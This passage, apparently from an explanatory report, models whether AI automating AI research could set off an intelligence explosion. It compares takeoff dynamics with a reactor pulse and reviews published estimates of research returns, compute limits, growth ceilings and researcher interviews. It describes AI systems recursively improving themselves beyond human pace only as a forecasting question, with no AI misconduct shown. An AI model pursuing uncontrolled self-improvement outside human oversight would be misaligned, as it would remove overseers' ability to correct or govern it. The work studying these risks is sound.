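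Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), add that a takeoff could go far even if diminishing returns slowed progress from the start. They suppose that AI has just automated all AI research, the number of chips stays fixed, and software quality first doubles in one month. With r at 0.7, below the threshold of 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The first five would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would become about 30 times better within a year. By their very rough comparison, that is about as much as the leading AI systems were gaining each year in 2025 from better software, more chips and higher spending combined.

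This result depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. If it took six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate for 2025, the second would take another eight, and there would be only one doubling in the first year. Eth and Davidson expect a much faster start because so many AI systems could do research at once. They also see no reason for the ceiling on software to lie just above the first systems able to do this research, since humans are only the first species clever enough for science and presumably not the cleverest possible.

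### Four frictions and the ways round them

Chan and colleagues make the most recent case for a large rise. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for Forethought's analysis.

The paper estimates how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues think could be ten times too high or too low.

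This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current systems, but it might cost far more at first. Forethought considers the possibility that early systems will need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency improvements would then lower the cost.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could keep such a workforce from setting off an explosion.

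Research has diminishing returns because easy ideas run out. Additional researchers may also duplicate one another's work, and important projects may be hard to divide among them. In a fully automated laboratory, however, each improvement in software also enlarges the workforce. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems (r > 1). Most estimates from past AI research suggest that it would, though with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how much progress would come first.

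**Compute and data.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, better software alone might be enough. They can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them predict more. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This should also work for much of AI research, where a program can quickly check whether a change helped. In biology, the checks are slower and cost more.

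A few tasks that AI can't yet do could hold up everything else, as in Jones's model. OpenAI's GPT-6, for instance, fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues reply that such tasks needn't hold up the rest if automation advances quickly enough. They rely on a theoretical study in which AI improves both software and hardware, so it doesn't show that improving software alone would be enough. They also acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

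Long training runs could limit how fast AI progresses. Developers could avoid some of them by improving existing models, or shorten them by making training more efficient. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and developers use the gain to make the next run three times shorter and the model ten times larger. If the first run took two months and every later run were a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. At some point, though, runs can't get any shorter, and then Ord's minimum generation time applies. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far these workarounds could go.

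The paper offers the most evidence on diminishing returns. For the other frictions, it mainly shows that ways around them are conceivable. It says that AI hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The team invited 182 people. Of the 25 who took part, it found seven through their publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies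 would do with such systems, and the risks. Field then sorted the answers into themes, and the team used Anthropic's AI model Claude to classify people's positions on some questions.

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 interviews also contained technical doubts about explosive growth, which means many interviewees were both worried and sceptical. Compute was the most common constraint, mentioned 11 times, while data was mentioned five times. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

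Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. One company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections to AI proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so a person's employer may reflect their opinion instead of causing it.

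The sample was small and not random, and only one in seven of those invited took part, so 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the views of AI researchers in general. People who find the subject important were probably more willing to talk about it. The interviews also predate the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds. They are more useful as a record of people's reasons. Researchers who disagreed about the outcome often named the same obstacles.

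### Where the two cases part

Four disagreements remain. The first is about returns to research, and whether a growing automated workforce makes up for the rising difficulty of new ideas, and for how many doublings. The second is about compute, mainly whether small experiments can replace large ones. The third is about coordination, because millions of AI researchers contribute much less if they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. The fourth is about how far the ceiling is above the first systems that can do all the research.

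A single brake could cause an early stall if it were strong enough and AI couldn't get around it, whereas a late plateau requires every brake to be weak or removable for a long time. But most arguments for a late plateau assume a fixed number of chips to see what software could do alone. In practice, companies would keep buying chips during a takeoff, which would weaken the brake that advocates of an early stall rely on most.

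## How far a self-limiting takeoff could climb

The level at which a self-limiting AI takeoff would stop corresponds to the total energy released in a reactor pulse. The Nordheim–Fuchs model predicts that energy, and the equation it uses also appears in models of AI growth.

### The reactor pulse as an S-curve

As before, the power during a pulse is (ρₚE − αE²/2C)/ℓ, where E is the energy released so far, ρₚ the excess reactivity, α the strength of the brake, C the fuel's heat capacity and ℓ the neutron lifetime. Power is the rate at which E grows, so we can rewrite this as

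dE/dt = (ρₚ/ℓ) × E × (1 − E/M), where M = 2Cρₚ/α

This is the logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. While E is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the energy grows exponentially at the rate ρₚ/ℓ. As E approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. (Released energy doesn't split nuclei. But while the power grows exponentially, the energy released so far stays in proportion to it, so one can stand in for the other.)

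In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses the same equation for AI capability, A, that runs into a damping term:

dA/dt = gA − gA²/M

The initial growth rate is g and the ceiling is M. The second term is negligible at first, but it grows with the square of capability, A, and cancels the first term when A reaches M.

We can separate speed from height by changing one input at a time in the two-dollar TRIGA pulse:

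| | Initial growth rate | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dollar pulse | 175 per second | 11.2 MJ |
| Neutron lifetime halved | 350 per second | 11.2 MJ |
| Excess above one dollar doubled | 350 per second | 22.4 MJ |
| Temperature coefficient halved | 175 per second | 22.4 MJ |

Halving the neutron lifetime speeds up the start of a chain reaction as much as doubling the excess does, but only doubling the excess releases more energy. Likewise, a fast start to an AI takeoff wouldn't by itself mean a high ceiling. To predict the ceiling, we would need to know both the excess and the strength of the negative feedback.

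This assumes that nothing else changes during the climb. A reactor pulse ends before much heat can leave the fuel, but an AI takeoff that lasted years would give companies time to build more chips. A slow takeoff could therefore end higher than a fast one that began with the same hardware.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. The growth rate is g × (1 − A/M), so when capability reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. If the ceiling were a million times above the starting point, sixteen of the twenty doublings would pass before the rate had fallen even that much. Measurements of AI progress are far too rough to show such a small change reliably.

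How much further capability rises after the peak depends on what the negative feedback responds to. In Ord's equation, capability rises fastest at half the ceiling, so only one doubling remains. In the earlier example, where each doubling lowered the multiplication factor by 0.02, capability still rose a thousandfold after the peak.

In real fuel, the simple formula tends to underestimate the total energy. Barros, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Fuchs-Nordheim model including heat capacity variation*, let the heat capacity rise with temperature, as it does in a TRIGA. Each megajoule warms the fuel a little less than the one before, so the negative feedback builds up more slowly. This raises the peak power of their three-dollar pulse from 297 to 327 MW, and solving their equation gives about a fifth more total energy. Trkov and Snoj (2024), who collected data from every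 pulse at a Slovenian TRIGA since 1991, also found that the simple models predict less energy than a more detailed computer model. A forecaster could make a similar mistake about AI by measuring how quickly research gets harder at the start of a takeoff and assuming that rate stays constant.

### Growth to infinity and the minimum loop time

Many models of a takeoff begin with growth faster than exponential. For instance, if the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability, capability that starts at 1 reaches 2 after half a unit of time, 10 after 0.9 units and infinity after one. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects capability to literally become infinite. He asks what would have to be true for growth even to head in that direction.

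Such equations unrealistically assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. If research instead comes in rounds, and each round adds the square of the current capability, then capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds.

Ord's point that a minimum loop time rules out infinite growth is part of a broader theorem. Capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if both the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time and the gains add up to an unlimited total.

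Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so capability never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and capability is infinite by then even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it. In this example, shortening the rounds matters more than increasing the gain from each one.

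Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the research that makes chips faster. Each doubling of chip speed would make the AI work twice as fast, so if the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

Suppose, though, that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3¾ years, but then chips double at a constant rate of four times a year. After four years they are 32 times their original speed instead of infinitely fast, and after five years they are 512 times as fast. Ignoring any slowing near the top, they would reach a ceiling of a million times the original speed after about 7¾ years, compared with just under four years without the minimum. The minimum loop time delays the climb but doesn't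 lower the ceiling, much as a longer neutron lifetime slows a reactor pulse without changing its energy.

Some loops can already run in seconds, such as AI redesigning its own scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). But a better method for the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's best chips could take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

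Ord divides the resulting takeoff into four phases. Growth is exponential at the old human rate, then speeds up as AI takes over, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and levels off near the ceiling. If each pass through the loop added a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would rise about 300-fold in a year but never become infinite, though the speed-up could easily be mistaken for a climb towards infinity. Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an infinite climb. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

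Some measures of AI could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite, while its success rate would only reach 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a somewhat similar measure, based on the length of the tasks AI can complete. Even an infinite result would not show how well the AI handled harder tasks or other kinds of work.

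### Six possible ceilings

Ord lists six limits that could end the climb, and they lie at very different heights.

The highest limit on a takeoff is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. The limit set by resources is lower. An intelligence that used the energy of all 200 billion stars in the galaxy might be more capable than one that used only the Sun's.

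Two more limits come from particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best possible algorithm on the same chips. Training data could cap some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. A weakness in the first system could also stall the climb before it reached any of the other limits.

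Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might end far below the highest limit, and that different takeoffs might end at different levels. A growing system could also become so large and complicated that it was hard to improve, even though a better design existed. Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that only the highest limit matters, and so treat the resulting AI as practically all-knowing.

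A new kind of chip or learning algorithm would lift the technological ceilings, but if available energy were the limit, only more energy or more efficient use of it would help.

### Burtsev's rising and falling ratio

Burtsev's model holds the ceiling fixed and varies the strength of the feedback. Capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the frontier, the most the current approach to AI can achieve. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

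Research gets harder on the way up. Without any help from AI, its productivity falls as (1 − x)², so the same research effort achieves a quarter as much at the AGI threshold as today, and only 4% as much at superintelligence. AI's contribution depends on a feedback gain, which varies between scenarios, and on the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. This share starts at a half and approaches 1 as capability rises. The reproduction number, which is the AI counterpart of k, is then

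feedback gain × surviving share × (1 − x)/2

As capability grows, the surviving share rises but the remaining room, 1 − x, shrinks, so the ratio rises until x is about 0.2 and then falls. With a gain of 3, the ratio starts at 0.75, passes 1 at x = 0.11 and peaks at only 1.06. It is back below 1 by x = 0.30, well before AGI. With a gain of 15, it stays above 1 until x = 0.87, beyond the threshold for superintelligence.

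The scenarios differ only in the feedback gain:

| Scenario | Gain | Highest ratio | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

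Stronger feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence far more than the time to AGI, because its effects build up as AI advances. Between the weakest and the strongest feedback, the time to AGI falls to about a fifth, while the time from AGI to superintelligence falls from 53 years to less than six months. Fairly slow progress to AGI would therefore be poor evidence that the next stage would be slow too.

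But the spread in the last column comes from the spread in the inputs, which Burtsev assumed rather than measured. In the two fastest scenarios, the ratio is already above 1 at the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly calibrates a closely related condition and finds that current feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

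Burtsev's model also assumes the ceiling. Every scenario approaches the same frontier, however strong the feedback, whereas doubling the excess in a reactor pulse doubles the total energy. The scale is also arbitrary. Burtsev bases capability on how much cheaper AI makes a set of research tasks, then sets the frontier to 1 without specifying the cost reduction, so tasks at the frontier could be a thousand times cheaper or a trillion times cheaper.

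The placement of the thresholds matters just as much. If superintelligence were at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the scenario without feedback would take 216 years to reach it rather than 96. If it were above 1, no amount of feedback would be enough to reach it until a new approach moved the frontier.

Burtsev also tests a limit on computing power. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it takes nearly 16 years to reach the level superintelligence needs, which lengthens the 12-year interval in the weak scenario by about four years. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs, there is no delay. In this model, the hardware limit affects the timing but does not move the software frontier.

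Sharing improvements also shortens the interval considerably. In the earlier scenario where three laboratories exchange their advances, it is 2.8 years, even though each puts in 20% less effort than in the scenarios above. Rival blocs that put in 20% more effort but share less take 4.5 years. These inputs are also illustrative.

### Growth spurts

A takeoff could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They imagine an AI system that depends on two algorithms, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, whose computing costs add up. The overall efficiency, A, is given by

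1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI research improves only the second algorithm. Suppose that this algorithm accounts for 90 of every 100 units of computing cost at the start:

| Improvement in A₂ | Cost of the improving part | Cost of the other part | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | – |
| 9 times | 10 | 10 | 5 times |
| 90 times | 1 | 10 | 9.1 times |
| 900 times | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 times |

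At first, a 1% improvement in the second algorithm improves the whole system by 0.9%. After a 90-fold improvement, another 1% is worth only 0.09%. The overall gain can never exceed ten times, however good the second algorithm becomes. If that algorithm had accounted for only half the cost at the start, the limit would be a factor of two, and if it had accounted for 99%, the limit would be 100. (Jones's limits on research speed come from similar arithmetic.)

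Early in the spurt, the feedback could be strong enough to look like self-sustaining acceleration, because each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one and nearly all of the gain carries over to the whole system. The other algorithm stalls progress only once it accounts for most of the computation.

Some algorithms also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations use only half of a chip's capacity, they can improve at most twofold. Other algorithmic gains have been much larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of its training fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

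They expect AI to help most where testing a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new type of model. If so, the first spurts may come from the parts that are easiest to test, which may not have the most room to improve. The stall would end if AI learned to improve the other algorithm too, and another spurt could follow.

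AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. A lack of data could hold back skills that are hard to practise or grade, even while software efficiency rose sharply. How high the takeoff climbed would then depend on which abilities were measured.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) effective compute could grow before reaching the ceiling. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the quality of the software that uses it. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

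The software estimate starts with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, based on the same increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each calculation were equally useful in both the brain and GPT-6, software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's efficiency.

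The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within the constraints of biology. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that such factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That makes 9 to 15 in total, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. With about ten erasures per calculation, a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement, though the current type of chip can achieve only about two of them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond the limit.

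Forethought uses energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Their share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about five orders of magnitude more energy, and capturing all the Sun's energy would add another nine.

These factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up:

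| What AI improves | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software only | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 23 |
| The same, using all the Sun's energy | 32 |

Twelve orders of magnitude is far more than the 700-fold gain since GPT-2, which was nearly three. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the whole range of AI software is improving, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. Twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the slower pace and 12 years at the faster one.

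Davidson and Houlden estimated how much of this a takeoff would compress into a short time. They ran many simulations with different values for three inputs: the initial boost from automating AI research, the returns to further research and how far software is from its limits. They concluded that a takeoff driven by software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes gains from better and more plentiful chips.

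The probabilities depend on the assumed distance to the limits, which is the least certain input. Discussing the paper on LessWrong, one of its authors said they had asked various people how far software could improve beyond the brain, then had others review the answers. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than the range they had simulated. A wider range would make very large takeoffs more likely, but it would also include lower ceilings, which would end some takeoffs sooner. Forethought's estimate of twelve isn't an independent check, because it relies on the same work for everything beyond the brain.

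More effective compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed at tasks with no clear way to grade the results, even with unlimited effective compute. The ceiling could therefore be much higher for writing efficient code, for example, than for political judgement.

A takeoff might stop far short of these limits. Forethought's limit for software, twelve orders of magnitude, is about 40 doublings. The earlier example, in which each doubling lowered the multiplication factor by 0.02, ran for half as many. If each doubling lowered the factor by 0.01 instead, that takeoff would run almost exactly to the limit. The physical limits allow either outcome, or a much earlier stall, so the height of a software takeoff may depend mainly on how much harder each doubling makes the next.

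## Whether diminishing returns would stop the growth

Economists have a standard equation for how research gets harder as it succeeds. Applied to AI research, it shows when a growing automated workforce would make up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The research equation

Let A be software quality, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a given amount of compute yields, and let E be the amount of research labour. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

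dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, for instance because some researchers repeat one another's work.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. At β = 1 the growth rate halves with every doubling, so software improves by the same absolute amount each year.

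Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Some improvements make the researchers more capable instead of more numerous, and Chan and colleagues assume that these count equally, though they call the assumption "potentially questionable". Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

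dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate is then c × A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β. This is the condition that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. With λ at 1 and β at 1.43, r is still 0.7, but each doubling takes 35% longer, as in Eth and Davidson's earlier example.

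### Chips and the rising cost of ideas

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Their most famous example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

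This sounds like a strong brake, but the same figures imply a high r. When progress is steady, the growth in research effort just makes up for the growth in difficulty. That means λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so r was roughly 5. Chip progress didn't explode, because companies had to hire more chip researchers rather than getting them automatically from denser chips.

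The figure for labour alone would be lower, because Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Still, the spending-based figure shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" does not imply "r is below 1", since the first claim requires only that β be above zero.

### Slowing down without stopping

Even an r below 1 would not produce a plateau in capability. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, and that software at first improves at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace for training efficiency. Starting from A = 1, with compute fixed and AI doing all the research, software quality rises as follows:

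| After | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 2 years | 12 | 40 |
| 5 years | 84 | 10,000 |
| 10 years | 520 | 107 million |

The columns differ enormously, but growth in the slower one never levels off. After ten years, software is still improving at a rate of one doubling every two and a half years, whereas a reactor pulse ends at a definite total energy.

If the supply of compute also grows, even the slowdown ends. Let n be the growth rate of compute. More chips run more AI researchers, and with r below 1 the growth rate of software settles at

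n × r/(1 − r)

At r = 0.7, software would end up growing at 2.3 times the rate of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a laboratory's research compute grew at that pace, its software would eventually double every three months, down from 4.5 months at the start. In this case the rate of progress levels off, but capability keeps growing exponentially.

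The research workforce, which depends on both compute and software, grows at n/(1 − r), where n is the growth rate of compute. The factor 1/(1 − r) multiplies compute growth just as 1/(1 − k) multiplies an outside source of neutrons in a subcritical pile. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be very fast as long as companies keep adding chips.

### Estimates of r

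The main estimates of r for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They compared the growth of algorithmic efficiency in three subfields with the growth of research labour, which they measured by counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

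In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared these with his own figures and other published ones, including an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
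| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but nearly every range includes values on both sides of it.

Estimates of r vary widely because r is one uncertain growth rate divided by another. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly increase in both algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which gives r = 1. But the estimates they cite for the efficiency gain range from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to the tenfold figure mentioned earlier. With the same growth in effort, r would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

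Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to project what would happen after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

This projection becomes less believable toward its end. After 17 months, software would be doubling every two weeks, but a leading training run can take three months or more. The equation reaches infinity about two months later, though Ord's minimum generation time would begin to matter well before then.

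They also give several reasons why the true r may differ from the estimates. It may be lower, because computing power grew over the same period and may have caused some of the progress that the estimates attribute to software. It may be higher, because most estimates cover only the main stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as better ways for a model to use tools. Making AI researchers more capable may also speed up progress more than a proportional increase in their number would, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

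Other problems could make r higher or lower than estimated. A count of authors misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and their numbers may have grown faster or slower than the number of authors. Existing estimates measure the compute needed to train a model to a given level, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in a takeoff.

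### A λ above 1

The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow a λ above 1. Perhaps researchers do help one another that much, but there are also two mundane explanations, and they have very different consequences.

The first is that the number of authors grew more slowly than the true research effort, because other inputs grew too. If true effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, then λ is really 0.7. With β unchanged, r also halves, to about 0.69, and the prediction changes from an explosion to a slowdown.

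The second possibility is that λ and β are both too high but their ratio is about right. During steady growth, the data determine only the ratio, so two overestimates can cancel out. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.505, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 32 months instead of 17. Reaching that speed also takes 17 doublings of software quality instead of 8.5, so software is more likely to hit a ceiling before then.

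Chan and colleagues don't discuss why λ comes out so high. Until someone explains it, the 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of what r = 1.39 could mean. There is a good chance that the true pace would be slower.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to treating software quality as a single number. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI can do per unit of compute.

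With compute and human labour fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration needs AI efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do eventually limit the pace of research, as in Benjamin Jones's model. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more of the work, but the supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so the same compute has to be spread across more tasks.

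Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the outcome depends on the lower one. For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling, and got a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives returns of 1.07, so doubling research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling of effort.

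He measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimated from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that AI can't yet do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more training compute, he got capability returns of 3.45.

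Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80%, and the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

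He warns that the 49% depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and they cover different periods from the staffing figures. The capability estimate assumes that real research tasks vary in length the same way as the tasks in METR's tests. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and it never reaches full automation. It counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient at that task, which may greatly understate the AI's value.

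Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 is close to the r of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, but it adds little independent support, because both estimates divide a similar rate of software progress by a similar rate of hiring and draw on the same study of training efficiency. Tadepalli also gives a reason to watch the cost of running AI researchers. In his model, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% from its central value would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved.

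### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI would have to help research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, they must improve by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to raise the score by one point. At r = 1, research effort has to grow by the same proportion to keep progress from slowing. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

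To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

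The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that human labour is only part of what research needs. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and gave reasons to doubt even that figure. A twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point.

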